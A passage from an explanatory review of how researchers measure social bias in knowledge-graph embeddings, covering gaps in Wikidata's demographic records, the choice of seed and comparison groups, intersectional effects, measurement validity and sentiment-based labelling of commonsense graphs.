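Kronk's data are probably incomplete, though. Wikidata already had about 7.5 million people with a recorded gender in 2022, a million more than Kronk's total, which includes people without one. The shares are more useful than the totals, but they could also be wrong if the missing people differ from the rest. It is also hard to tell whether missing gender values rose because editors now add people faster than they record gender, or because the download was incomplete.

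### Ethnicity and religion

Kronk found an ethnicity for only 78,065 people, or 1.2%. African Americans were the largest group, at 22.4% of those people, followed by Han Chinese people at 18.2%, Ashkenazi Jews at 14.1% and Euro-Americans at 12.8%. That is roughly 17,500 African Americans and 10,000 Euro-Americans, although white Americans presumably outnumber Black Americans in Wikidata by a wide margin. Editors seem to record ethnicity mainly when they consider it worth noting, which they often don't for white people.

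Sexual orientation shows the same pattern more clearly. Kronk found 15,240 people with a recorded sexual orientation, 75.5% of whom were not heterosexual. Kronk's statistical tests also suggest that whether Wikidata records someone's ethnicity or sexual orientation depends on what that ethnicity or orientation is, although such tests can't prove this. If so, the people with a recorded ethnicity are a poor sample of their group, and collecting more records in the same way would not improve the sample.

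A seed may also cover only part of the group it names. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, the seed "Jewish" stood for 1,588 people, while Kronk's figures imply that about 11,000 people are labelled "Ashkenazi Jewish". If the two labels are separate entities, a test that uses only "Jewish" as a seed could miss most of the Jewish people whose ethnicity is recorded.

There seems to be no recent count of religion across all of Wikidata, but the gaps are large even where religion ought to be easy to find. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* looked up the people profiled by the LGBTQ Religious Archives Network, an online archive about leaders of LGBTQ religious movements. Two-thirds had no Wikidata entry, and only 38.6% of the existing entries stated a religion.

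Uneven records can produce a bias score by themselves. In Fisher and colleagues' comparison of "Islam" with "Catholic", "model" is among the 20 most Islamic occupations. Their data had 240 Muslim models and 37 Catholic ones, but 26,860 Catholic priests. There are certainly more than 37 Catholic models. Editors probably record Catholicism mostly for clergy, so that a Catholic model usually has no religion in the graph. The embedding then learns that models are more often Muslim than Catholic, which reflects editors' habits more than models' actual religions.

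### Missing records, unstable vectors and a choice of two seeds

A group can drop out of a bias test because the graph does not record it, because its vector depends on too few people, or because the researcher chose two other groups. These problems look alike in the results but need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The graph does not record the group | Catholic models, most white Americans | Better records, or another source of data |
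| Too few people shape the seed's vector | "agender", with 27 uses | Margins of error, broader categories, or a method that does not use the seed |
| The researcher chose two other seeds | Han Chinese people in a test of "Jewish" against "African American" | More seeds, with no new data |

No formula can make up for missing records, but a researcher can at least report how many people have no value for the attribute and check whether their occupations differ from those of people who have one.

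For unstable vectors, the size of the problem can be estimated. In the distance form of TransE, training pulls a seed towards the average of p + g over the people who have that value, where p is a person's vector and g is the vector for the gender or ethnicity relation. If those people were a random sample of a larger group, the error in the average would be about 1/√n of the typical difference between people:

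| Seed | People (n) | Error relative to the difference between people |
|---|---|---|
| hijra | 1 | 100% |
| agender | 27 | 19% |
| non-binary | 510 | 4.4% |
| Jewish (Fisher and colleagues) | 1,588 | 2.5% |
| African American (Fisher and colleagues) | 16,280 | 0.8% |
| female | 1,825,280 | 0.07% |

When a seed term applies to only one person, its vector is little more than a copy of that person's vector, so a test using it would have the same problem as the comparison of Barack and Michelle Obama. Training the embedding ten times and averaging the scores would not help much, because the same person would determine most of the seed's vector every time.

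A broader category includes more people, but it can hide differences between them and misdescribe them. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* puts all politicians whom Wikidata does not label male or female into one "non-binary" group of about 67. The labels in this group include "transgender female" and "transgender male", so trans women and trans men are apparently classed as non-binary. "All other recorded genders" would have been a more accurate name.

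### Why two seeds cannot place a third group

In the dot-product form of TransE, the update-based score of an occupation o is α(male − female) · o. This formula does not include the vector for "non-binary", so the score does not measure how the occupation relates to non-binary people.

Suppose "male" is (1, 0), "female" is (−1, 0) and "non-binary" is (0, 1). Two occupations with the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) both score zero on the male–female scale. They look neutral even though the embedding associates the first very strongly with non-binary people and places the second in the opposite direction from them.

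A score of zero means only that the occupation has the same dot product with both seeds, so a score near zero does not mark a place for non-binary people between men and women.

A researcher can add a third group to the formula by computing a second difference, such as (non-binary − female) · o. Two differences are enough for three groups, because subtracting one from the other compares "male" with "non-binary". In general, k groups need k − 1 scores. For nationality, that could mean hundreds of scores for each occupation, which is a practical reason to show only a few comparisons but does not justify treating one pair as the whole result.

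The choice of comparison group can even reverse a result. Suppose an occupation has a dot product of 0.5 with group A, 0.2 with group B and 0.7 with group C:

| Group A compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| B | +0.30 |
| C | −0.20 |
| The plain average of B and C | +0.05 |
| The average weighted by size, with 9,000 people in B and 1,000 in C | +0.25 |

Group A and the occupation are the same in every row. "Publisher" came out as a Jewish occupation in comparison with "African American", but it might not have in comparison with "Han Chinese". A claim that an embedding links a job with a group should therefore always name the comparison group, and it is more convincing if it holds for several.

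### Black women as a group

Separate scores for gender and ethnicity can both be zero even if an embedding, or the data behind it, treats Black women very differently from everyone else. Here is an invented example with four groups of equal size. The figures are the share of each group that holds a certain job:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| White | 3% | 1% | 2% |
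| Average | 2% | 2% | |

Women hold the job as often as men, and Black people as often as white people, so a count by gender alone or ethnicity alone shows no difference. But Black women are a third as likely to hold the job as Black men or white women.

Running the update-based measure twice does not solve this. Scores in DistMult, ComplEx and the dot-product form of TransE are linear in the person's vector, so moving that vector towards "female" and then towards "African American" changes the score by the sum of the two separate changes. The measure therefore misses any effect of being a Black woman beyond the sum of the effects of being Black and being a woman. Wikidata also stores gender and ethnicity as separate triples, so there is normally no "Black woman" entity to use as a seed.

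The embedding itself may still treat Black women differently, since each of them has her own trained vector. To find out, a researcher would have to select people by both gender and ethnicity and compare the groups' average vectors or link-prediction error rates. Error rates are better because they compare only people who hold a given job, while average vectors also reflect who holds it.

Kronk reports that 36.5% of the people labelled African American are women, compared with 28.7% for Wikidata as a whole. That comes to about 6,400 women, enough for at least a rough test. Perhaps Wikidata covers Black women relatively well, or perhaps editors are more likely to record ethnicity for them than for Black men.

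The overall figure for gender does not show how widely the share of women varies between ethnic groups, from 42.1% among Afro-Germans to 18.4% among Han Chinese people and 12.6% among Bengalis. The figures for Bengali and Arab people are identical to those for speakers of Bengali and Arabic, so one pair may be a mistake.

Other combinations are too rare in the records to study this way. Among the people profiled by the LGBTQ Religious Archives Network who had Wikidata entries and were not listed as allies, only 19, or 9.6%, had both a religion and a queer identity on record. All of them were in the archive because of work that connects the two.

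### What "Bad Seeds" found for words

Researchers on word embeddings have studied seed choice more closely. In *Bad Seeds*, Maria Antoniak and David Mimno (2021) gathered seed lists from earlier bias studies and tested them on three collections of English text. They found that studies often reuse lists from other contexts with little explanation, and that different lists for the same group can give different results on the same text. The results also depend on how common the words are and on their part of speech. For methods that subtract the vectors of paired words, pairing the same words differently can change the result. Some lists also contain stereotypes, so the researcher's assumptions about a group become part of the measurement.

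Some of these problems disappear when the seeds are entities. "Female" in Wikidata has no plural and no second meaning, and with one seed on each side there is only one way to pair them. Frequency still matters, since a rare entity such as "agender" would have a less stable vector. The definition of the group matters just as much, because someone must decide whether "Jewish" includes "Ashkenazi Jewish" and whether "female" includes "transgender female".

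Entities still have the disadvantage of lacking near-synonyms to swap in. The nearest substitute for "female" is "cisgender female", which had 21 uses in 2021, so if that seed gave a different result, the reason would probably be only that 21 people are too few. Antoniak and Mimno's main recommendation, to document and test the seeds, applies to knowledge graphs too, but the testing therefore has to rely more on retraining the embedding and changing the comparison group.

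### Are there too few non-binary people to study?

Das, Soni and colleagues defend using two genders in AuditLP by saying that Wikidata has extremely few non-binary people. This is a reasonable concern for a test that looks at one occupation in one country at a time. Metilli and Paolini counted 585 non-binary people in Wikidata in April 2022. No country other than the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Brazil was the birthplace of ten or more of them.

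But AuditLP accepts occupations with only two men and two women in a region, and Wikidata had 98 non-binary actors. The embedding studies have also treated small groups inconsistently. Fisher and colleagues used "Jewish", and by the estimate above, the vector for "non-binary" would be less than twice as noisy as the one for "Jewish".

A test could also combine all occupations. If each of the 585 people had one occupation, AuditLP would put about 58 of them in its test set. If the network found 90% of their occupations, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Testing everyone in turn would reduce this to about 2.4 points, but would require training the embedding twice, with a different half of the occupation triples hidden each time, and training five small networks for each run. The result would show whether predictions are much worse for non-binary people in general, but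 not whether they are worse for a particular job.

Researchers can also study a small group without an embedding. Metilli and Paolini counted occupations. The most common among non-binary people were actor (98), writer (90), singer (58), artist (37) and LGBTI rights activist (35). Among men and women, the most common include researcher, politician, teacher and various kinds of athlete. Metilli and Paolini suggest that discrimination keeps non-binary people out of some jobs, that people in those jobs are less open about their gender, or that editors pay more attention to some fields than to others. For researchers, they suspect that many entries have the wrong gender. The group has only 585 people, so someone could check much of this by reading the entries and their sources.

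Wikidata has about 8 non-binary people per 100,000, which Metilli and Paolini compare with an estimate of about 360 per 100,000 in the population. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the estimate comes from a report on adults in the United States today and Wikidata covers people from every country and century. But the low number is still a finding, because omission is a form of representational harm, and researchers who drop the group at the start cannot report it.

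### The risks of recording more

More complete records would improve the tests but could harm the people they describe. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), a paper on the approach of the organisation Queer in AI, warns that collecting more data about queer people exposes them to privacy risks and even violence. Most datasets include so few queer people that basic demographic details can be enough to identify someone. In Wikidata, knowing a person's country of birth and that they are non-binary would narrow the search to fewer than ten people for nearly every country, so removing names from a research dataset would offer them little protection.

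Wikidata's entries identify people by name, so an entry can reveal something a person had not made public or make them easier to target. Wikidata marks some properties as possible privacy violations, but "sex or gender" is not one of them, according to American Libraries' *Too Much Information?* (2022).

Guessing the missing values would avoid the need to ask people, but it creates the same errors that the bots made. Saletti, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *DIVINWD*, used a commercial service to infer scientists' gender from their names where Wikidata had none. They acknowledge that the service excludes non-binary people, reportedly counts too many men, and may be less accurate for some cultures than for others. They advise stating how much of the data is inferred and comparing the results with and without it. Researchers who test embeddings could similarly leave out gender triples that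 have no source or came from a bot, and check whether the bias scores change.

Wikidata is stricter about sexual orientation, which editors may add only if the person has stated it unambiguously or if historians widely agree on it after the person's death. Applying this rule to gender and ethnicity would protect people better and prevent many errors. But it would also leave far fewer records, and probably a more lopsided set, since few people announce that they are white or cisgender. For bias tests, it may be safer to ask volunteers for their demographic details in a separate study and publish only totals. However, the volunteers would need Wikidata entries, and few non-binary people have one.

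## Do the measures capture social bias? The survey by Kraft and Usbeck

Kraft and Usbeck concluded in their 2022 survey that researchers often judge a bias measure for knowledge graph embeddings by whether its results look like stereotypes they already know. They argue that the measures need a proper test of construct validity, to find out whether a score captures social bias or something else that varies with it.

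### Eighteen papers

Kraft and Usbeck searched Google Scholar for titles that paired a term such as "knowledge graph", "ontologies" or "relation extraction" with one such as "bias", "fairness" or "harms". They kept peer-reviewed publications from 2010 onward that dealt with social bias, which left 18 papers. Searches of three other databases added none. In an interview about the survey, Kraft said that the low number shows how little attention the subject has received.

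Only seven of the 18 papers measure or reduce bias in embeddings. The others concern the graphs' contents or how people and programs build the graphs. A search by title can also miss relevant work. Keidar and colleagues cite *Compositional fairness constraints for graph embeddings* (2019), by Bose and Hamilton, as an earlier attempt at debiasing. That paper is not among the 18, probably because its title lacks the word "knowledge".

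The survey's main criticism nevertheless fits the papers well. Du and colleagues note that their individual scores lean male for engineers and lawyers and female for models and actors, and they take this match with stereotypes as a sign of validity. Keidar and colleagues found that TransE associates England most with mathematicians, biologists and football players, and the United States most with television directors, television producers and screenwriters. They suggest that a historical stereotype linking England to science and the United States to entertainment may remain, but the result may only reflect how many Americans in the graph work in television.

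This kind of check is hard to fail, because researchers can treat a score that matches a stereotype as confirmation and one that doesn't as a discovery. Fisher and colleagues presented "publisher" as a Jewish occupation that simple counts would have missed. Du and colleagues took the female-leaning score for "animator" as a sign that their measure depends on more than the gender ratio. Either interpretation could be right, but a partly random measure would also produce some familiar results and some surprising ones. The check would be more convincing if, before computing the scores, researchers wrote down which way they expected occupations to lean.

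### Seven kinds of validity

The test that Kraft and Usbeck ask for comes from the social sciences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted it to computer systems. Nobody can observe a construct such as teaching ability or medical need directly, so researchers measure something else and assume the two are related. One of the paper's examples is a type of program that American health-care providers use to choose patients for extra care. It treats expected costs as a stand-in for need. But people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access, so expected costs partly measure access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such program selected were Black.

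Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability separately. They mention a New York teacher whose rating went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. For validity, they distinguish seven kinds:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that does not.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with those of other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
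- Discriminant validity: the results vary with other constructs only as far as those constructs are really related to this one.
- Predictive validity: the results predict related facts that the measure does not use.
- Hypothesis validity: the results support interesting hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the results, including the effects on society, are acceptable.

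Validity is always a matter of degree, so a measure does not simply pass or fail. The table shows how far researchers have tested the main measures for knowledge graphs:

| Measure | What researchers tested | Result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourli and Pitoura's projection | Agreement with counts in Wikidata | Correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with TransH, near zero with TransE | Agreement with the workforce or with people's beliefs |
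| Update-based measure of Fisher and colleagues | Plausibility of the top 20 occupations; later, agreement with the census | Mostly plausible lists; a correlation of 0.47 or 0.59, depending on how the scores are averaged | Effect on an application such as fact-checking |
| Three measures of Keidar and colleagues | Agreement with one another | Opposite rankings of gender and nationality for TransE and DistMult | Agreement with any outside data |
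| Group bias of Du and colleagues | Agreement with the census | A correlation of 0.67 | Whether the score adds anything to the counts in the graph |
| AuditLP | Whether regions with similar bias patterns are alike in other ways | The northern groups are richer and have smaller gender gaps | Whether the amount of data explains the groups |

Whether a result supports a measure can depend on how bias is defined. Bourli and Pitoura's TransH projection correlates highly with the counts of men and women in each occupation. This is evidence of convergent validity if bias means unequal numbers of men and women in an occupation, but a problem for discriminant validity if bias means prejudice, because the score might reflect nothing but the counts.

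Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between two measures gives a false sense of security if nobody has validated either. For example, the projection and the update-based measure give the same ranking with the dot-product form of TransE, but only because they are the same formula apart from a constant and the sign.

AuditLP comes closest to a test of hypothesis validity. Das, Soni and colleagues compared their groups of regions on the World Economic Forum's Gender Gap Index, where a higher value means more equality between women and men. With TransE, the index averaged 0.75 in the first northern group and 0.67 in the southern one. But they grouped the regions by counting occupations in five categories, not by how much worse the predictions were for women, so the comparison does not show that predictions about women are worse in less equal countries. A researcher could test that by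 correlating the index with each country's average gap in true positive rates.

Discriminant validity is also in doubt for measures based on accuracy. Arduini and colleagues found that knowledge graph embeddings predict links more accurately for entities with more links. If women's entries in a graph have fewer links than men's, a model will probably be less accurate for women even if it treats entries with equal numbers of links alike. AuditLP would count this as gender bias. That may be reasonable, since editors might record less about women for unfair reasons, but the remedy would be to improve the entries rather than debias the vectors. Comparing men and women with equal numbers of links would help separate the effect of missing links from any bias in how the model treats gender.

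There seems to be no published study of what happens when people use these scores to make decisions, so consequential validity is the least tested of the seven. One risk is that a developer subtracts the gender direction, which makes every projection zero, takes this as proof of fairness, and releases an embedding that still contains a lot of information about gender.

### Four meanings of bias

Researchers have to define bias before they can test whether a measure captures it. Kraft and Usbeck found that most of the papers they surveyed had no clear working definition. Some also left unclear whether the bias was supposed to come from society, through the data, or from the algorithm. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues had made a similar complaint about research on language technology in their 2020 paper, *Language (Technology) is Power*.

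At least four meanings of "social bias" are in use, and the same model can be biased under one but not under another. Suppose a graph has 900 male and 100 female engineers. With everyone's occupation hidden, a model predicts that 900 men and 100 women in the graph are engineers. It is right about 810 of the men and 60 of the women.

| Meaning of bias | Verdict on the model | Measures that address it |
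|---|---|---|
| Unequal counts | Biased: it predicts nine men for every woman | Demographic parity, if the whole population has similar numbers of men and women |
| Amplification beyond the counts | Not biased: women are 10% of the engineers in both the data and the predictions | Bourli's comparison of top-ranked people with the data |
| Less accurate predictions for one group | Biased: it finds 90% of the male engineers and 60% of the female ones | AuditLP and the group bias of Du and colleagues |
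| A demeaning stereotype | Impossible to tell from these numbers | None of the embedding measures |

The meanings also lead to different conclusions in a real case. Kraft and Usbeck describe a test by Gaut and colleagues (2020) of a program that extracts facts from sentences. In the test data, more women than men had a recorded spouse, so the counts linked marriage more strongly with women. But the program recognised marriages more reliably when the sentence was about a man.

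Das and colleagues use "bias" in another way, close to amplification. They treat any difference between an embedding's ranking of occupations and a ranking by counts as bias that the algorithm added. By this definition, an embedding that exactly reproduced a very lopsided graph would have no bias.

Some definitions of fairness cannot hold at the same time. Suppose there are 1,000 men, 500 of them engineers, and 1,000 women, 100 of them engineers. A model finds 80% of the engineers in each group and wrongly accepts 10% of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is very different:

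| Group | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Women | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The model meets AuditLP's standard of fairness, which requires equal error rates, but fails the standard of equal precision that Keidar and colleagues describe in their text. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same conflict over COMPAS, a program that rates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes look mathematical but are about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

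Some researchers have since stated their definitions. Schwertmann and colleagues follow Blodgett and colleagues and define bias in predictions as a difference in performance between social groups. They add that the harm depends on the application and could be serious if a company used the predictions to assess job applicants. Das, Soni and colleagues adopt nearly the same definition for AuditLP, and it is clear enough to test. For data, however, Schwertmann and colleagues define bias as a strong imbalance compared with "some ideal distribution", and do not say which distribution is ideal. It could be equal numbers of men and women, the distribution in the actual workforce or the distribution among qualified people, and these would give different results.

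Kraft and Usbeck have a similar problem. They describe bias as an unfair difference in how a system represents groups, and fairness as the absence of bias, so each term depends on the other. They also require a measure of gender bias to cover all relevant aspects of gender bias, which is a lot to ask of one number. Jacobs and Wallach think it is more practical to state which understanding of a disputed construct a measure is meant to capture. By that standard, a narrow measure of accuracy gaps between men and women could be valid if researchers presented it as exactly that.

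*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), a more recent paper on AI evaluation, also focuses on turning a vague idea of unfairness into an explicit definition, which has to happen before anyone designs a test. For occupations, a definition could be that a model is biased if it ranks the correct job lower for women than for men with equally detailed entries. This definition rules out some scores, including the projection, which doesn't use correct answers.

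*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to language models that judge the output of other systems. If researchers used a language model to decide which associations in a knowledge graph are stereotypes, they would have to validate its judgements as well as the bias score.

### A true record and a fair basis for inference

A graph can be accurate and still be a poor basis for predictions about people. Kraft and Usbeck use American presidents as an example. If a past president's gender were missing, "male" would be the right guess, but a model that applied the same pattern to future candidates would wrongly treat a fact about the past as a rule. They describe this as the difference between the world as it is and the world as it should be.

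Janowicz and colleagues showed how easily a program makes this mistake. They took the popes, five-star generals and presidents of the United States from DBpedia, added each person's gender, and ran AMIE+, a program that searches a graph for general rules. For each of the three groups, it returned a rule, with very high confidence, that every member is male.

All three rules fit the data, but for different reasons. Popes are male by definition. The rank of five-star general was never exclusive to men, but the military no longer uses it, so the rule covers every case and will never apply to anyone new. The rule about presidents does apply to future cases, where it conflicts with what most people now accept. Neither AMIE+ nor a score function distinguishes between these reasons.

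Inference can also be unfair when it is only about the past. In the Wikidata extract that Fisher and colleagues used, male engineers outnumbered female ones by about 24 to 1. Suppose the gender of some other engineers were missing, and the ratio of men to women among them were the same. A program that always answered "male" would be right 96% of the time, and this high accuracy would hide that it had labeled every woman as male.

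Kraft and Usbeck conclude that knowledge graphs may be suitable as sources of historical facts but not for inferring various human attributes. The warning against inference is probably too broad, because inferring that a goalkeeper is an athlete harms nobody. But it is reasonable for gender and occupation, where the usual answer is often known to be wrong for a minority of people.

### Hostile and benevolent sexism

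Kraft and Usbeck point out that the gender measures lack, for example, the distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism, which the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske drew in 1997. Hostile sexism is open antagonism, such as the belief that women are not competent to lead. Benevolent sexism sounds kind but restricts women, for instance by treating them as naturally caring and in need of protection.

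A female-leaning score for "nurse" could reflect the belief that women make good nurses because they are gentle, or the belief that they should be nurses because they would make bad doctors. It could also reflect only the number of women who work as nurses. A triple such as (Florence Nightingale, has occupation, nurse) includes no information about attitudes, so an embedding trained on such triples has little basis for distinguishing these possibilities.

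The Wikidata results of Fisher and colleagues show how much one number can cover. Three occupations on their female list have exactly the same score, 0.101:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffragist | 689 | 54 | 93% |
| Textile artist | 714 | 195 | 79% |
| Prostitute | 195 | 23 | 89% |

The measure rates two associations as equally biased. The association of women with the campaign for their own right to vote mostly reflects history, but it would be demeaning for an embedding to predict that women in general are more likely to be prostitutes.

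One study in the survey tried to measure whether associations are favourable or unfavourable. Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) turned triples from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, into sentences, and had classifiers rate them as positive, neutral or negative. According to Kraft and Usbeck, several entities related to Islam came out as negative, while the results for Christian and Hindu entities were more mixed. There was no significant difference for gender.

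This could reveal some hostile stereotypes, but it would probably miss benevolent ones. "Nurse" was among the professions that came out as favoured, so a sentence linking women with nursing might well count as positive. The method would also have less material in Wikidata, which mostly records facts such as jobs and birthplaces.

### What the measures claim to do

A good defence of the current measures is that a researcher who measures associations does not have to decide which ones are unfair. Arguably the researcher should not, because someone who publishes a general-purpose measure cannot know what the data will be used for. Fisher and colleagues leave it to users to decide which occupations may vary with gender, and Keidar and colleagues present their scores as information for a practitioner. Radstok and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the data and not from the models, and that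 an expert is responsible for making sure the data are representative for the intended purpose.

Janowicz and colleagues make the best argument for this position. Removing an association is a value choice, because it depends on social norms that differ between countries. They warn that debiasing methods could also be used for censorship and manipulation. A government could use the same subtraction that removes gender from "engineer" to remove an ethnic group from "victim of persecution". If researchers built their own view of fairness into the formula, everyone who used it would adopt that view, perhaps without noticing.

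This defence works for modest claims. Showing that moving a person's vector towards "male" raises the score for "banker" requires no theory of justice. A reliable score is enough to draw attention to associations that somebody should look at. The link that Keidar and colleagues found between given names and occupations is useful in this way, even though its cause is unclear.

But the papers also make stronger claims. Fisher and colleagues define bias as a prejudice that people consider unfair, and they state in their abstract that "harmful social biases" are present in the embeddings, though elsewhere they write more cautiously of potential harm. Their experiments show that the associations exist, but they assume that the associations are unfair and harmful. They predict, for example, that a fact-checking system would be less likely to accept true facts about female politicians. They could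 have tested this by setting a threshold for acceptance and counting how many true facts about men and about women fell below it.

AuditLP's results give a rough idea of what such a test might find. A database that used its TransE version to check new entries would wrongly reject 10% of men's true occupations and 14% of women's. This is better evidence of harm than a list of gendered occupations. The gap depends on the model, though, because it averaged zero with CompGCN.

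Das, Soni and colleagues also go beyond their own definition when they describe occupations with accuracy gaps as male- or female-dominated. A model could easily be more accurate for male nurses than for female nurses even in a country where nearly all nurses are women.

Keidar and colleagues cite the warning about censorship and hope that a numerical method for choosing what to debias will reduce the risk. The method could make the choice more transparent, since others can check a published formula. But the choice is still not neutral, because somebody has to pick the measure, and their own measures rank different relations first for debiasing.

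## Combining several measures with human judgement

Kraft and Usbeck recommend assessing bias with several quantitative and qualitative measures together, on more dimensions than gender and occupation, and preferably in the task the embedding is meant for. Combining measures only helps if they can go wrong in different ways, so with dot-product TransE, Bourli and Pitoura's projection would add nothing to the update-based measure.

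In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured whether an association is flattering or insulting, which the embedding scores leave out. They tested two collections of everyday knowledge and had people check the results.

### Sentiment and regard in commonsense graphs

ConceptNet grew out of a project in which web users typed in commonsense statements, which it stores as triples such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). GenericsKB consists of general sentences taken from websites. In both, people may have presented their prejudices as common sense.

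Mehrabi and colleagues looked up 329 terms, most of them from an existing test of stereotypes in language models. The terms included 120 professions, 40 gendered words such as "grandmother" and "schoolboy", nearly 160 nationalities and places, and about a dozen religious terms. They treated professions as groups that may be insulted in the graph, not as attributes.

A program turned each triple into a sentence, hid the group's name, and labelled the sentence positive, negative or neutral for both sentiment and regard. VADER, a rule-based program, scored sentiment, which is the sentence's general tone. A language model that Emily Sheng and colleagues had trained in 2019 scored regard, which is how good or bad the sentence makes the group look. For example, "Nurses grieve for their patients" has a sad tone but reflects well on nurses.

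The prejudice score of a term t is the percentage of negative statements about it:

O⁻(t) = 100 × negative statements about t / all statements about t

If 12 of 200 statements about lawyers are negative, the score is 6. The favouritism score O⁺ is the percentage of statements that are positive. The variance of either score across the terms measures how unequally they are portrayed in the graph.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
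|---|---|---|
| Statements | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Highest negative regard for one term | 17% | 100% |
| Variance of negative regard | 8.74 | 238 |

"CEO" had a high share of positive regard, "politician" a high share of negative regard, and "psychologist" a high share of both. A negative share of 100% may reflect very little data. Some terms have thousands of statements and others hardly any, and a term whose only statement is negative would score 100%.

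### How well the labels matched people's judgement

Three crowdworkers each rated 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB as prejudice, favouritism or neutral. On ConceptNet, the sentiment labels agreed with the crowdworkers' ratings in 83.1% of cases and the regard labels in 75.4%. On GenericsKB, the figures were 70.3% and 60.9%. Mehrabi and colleagues call this reasonable agreement.

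That is too generous for ConceptNet, where the published error rates imply that people called roughly 80% of the sample neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have done about as well as the sentiment labels and better than the regard labels. The results for prejudice alone are more informative. The regard labels identified 70% of the statements that people considered prejudiced, but people considered only 34% of the flagged statements prejudiced. The sentiment labels identified just 26%, but people agreed with 53% of the flags.

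Reading the statements shows how such errors arise. Mehrabi and colleagues present "british" as an extreme case of a group with many negative and positive associations. The phrases behind the negative labels, shown in their appendix, include "accident and emergency", "blind man's buff" and "actual bodily harm". These look like dictionary entries marked as British usage, not opinions about British people. For "female", the phrases include "weaker sex", which is an insult, but also "cervical cancer".

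### What the labels add and what they miss

A regard classifier would probably rate "suffragist" and "prostitute" differently, although Fisher and colleagues' measure gave them the same score. The labels also let a researcher score one group, such as Muslims, without choosing a second group for comparison.

But the labels miss stereotypes that sound neutral or kind. Hiding the group's name keeps the classifier's bias about that group from affecting the labels, but it also makes it harder to detect stereotypes that depend on the group. For example, "They are good with money" sounds like praise if the reader doesn't know that the sentence is about Jews.

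The choice of terms has gaps too. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out non-binary people. About half of the religious terms concern Islam, and several, such as "Quran" and "Sharia", are not groups of people.

They also tested whether the bias reaches a system that adds new triples to a graph. This system, COMeT, is a language model trained on ConceptNet, and its output included (muslim, Causes, terrorism). They then trained it again without any triple that either classifier had labelled positive or negative:

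| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid common sense according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The filter hardly changed the automatic labels, but human raters saw a clear reduction in bias and an even larger loss of quality. For nationalities and places, the share of valid statements fell from 41.0% to 30.1%. Without the human ratings, the filter would have wrongly appeared to have almost no effect on either bias or quality.

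### Which harm a measure is about

Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, a paper first released as *What do bias measures measure?*, argue that researchers should name the harm before choosing a measure. They sorted 43 measures from language technology by five kinds of harm. The examples here apply their categories to knowledge graphs:

| Harm | Meaning | Example in a knowledge graph |
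|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | An overgeneralised belief about a particular group | Predicting "terrorist" for Muslims |
| Disparagement | Treating a group as less worthy of respect | "Lawyers are a menace" |
| Dehumanisation | Denying a group human qualities such as feeling or intelligence | A triple that likens a people to animals |
| Erasure | Too little representation of a group | Leaving non-binary people out |
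| Quality of service | A system that works less well for a group | Missing more women's occupations than men's |

Many measures mix up stereotyping and disparagement. One test that Dev and colleagues examined counted both "Canadians are nice", a stereotype, and "Uzbekistanis are bad", a general insult that could be applied to any nationality. Since Mehrabi and colleagues hide the group's name, their labels are better suited to measuring disparagement than stereotyping.

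Dev and colleagues also provide questions for documenting a measure, such as how its makers define bias, which groups they included and why, and whether a good score could prove that there is no bias. When the team applied these questions to the earlier work on regard, which Sheng had led, they found no explicit definition of bias. They warn that answering the questions does not make a measure valid, and may even make an invalid one seem valid. Their sorting is also a matter of judgement, and they describe it as centred on the United States.

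### Ratings by the people concerned

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people rate analogies from word embeddings, but crowdworkers may not know the stereotypes about a group or how much those stereotypes hurt. *SeeGULL* (2023) therefore recruited raters from the regions in question, across 16 countries. It showed them pairs of an identity and an attribute, which are close to triples, and asked whether each pair was a known stereotype, not whether they believed it. For comparison, a separate group who lived in the United States but identified with the same regions also rated pairs.

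*Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) points out that people rating a finished list can confirm or reject its statements, but can't add what the researchers failed to think of. Focus groups and workshops are better for finding new kinds of harm, while surveys are better for reaching more people.

For *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), interviewers telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and asked each for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country. The same participants then rated how offensive each stereotype was, from 1 to 5, and how widespread, from 1 to 4. The collection contains 3,534 stereotypes in English, many about ethnic groups that other collections omit. Interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English translation, so a study that used only English would probably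 underestimate the harm. *WarBias* (2026), a collection of stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and displaced people, also includes ratings of how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each claim.

These projects were made for testing language models. Their questions would work equally well for the associations that a knowledge graph embedding scores highly.

### Reading entries and asking editors

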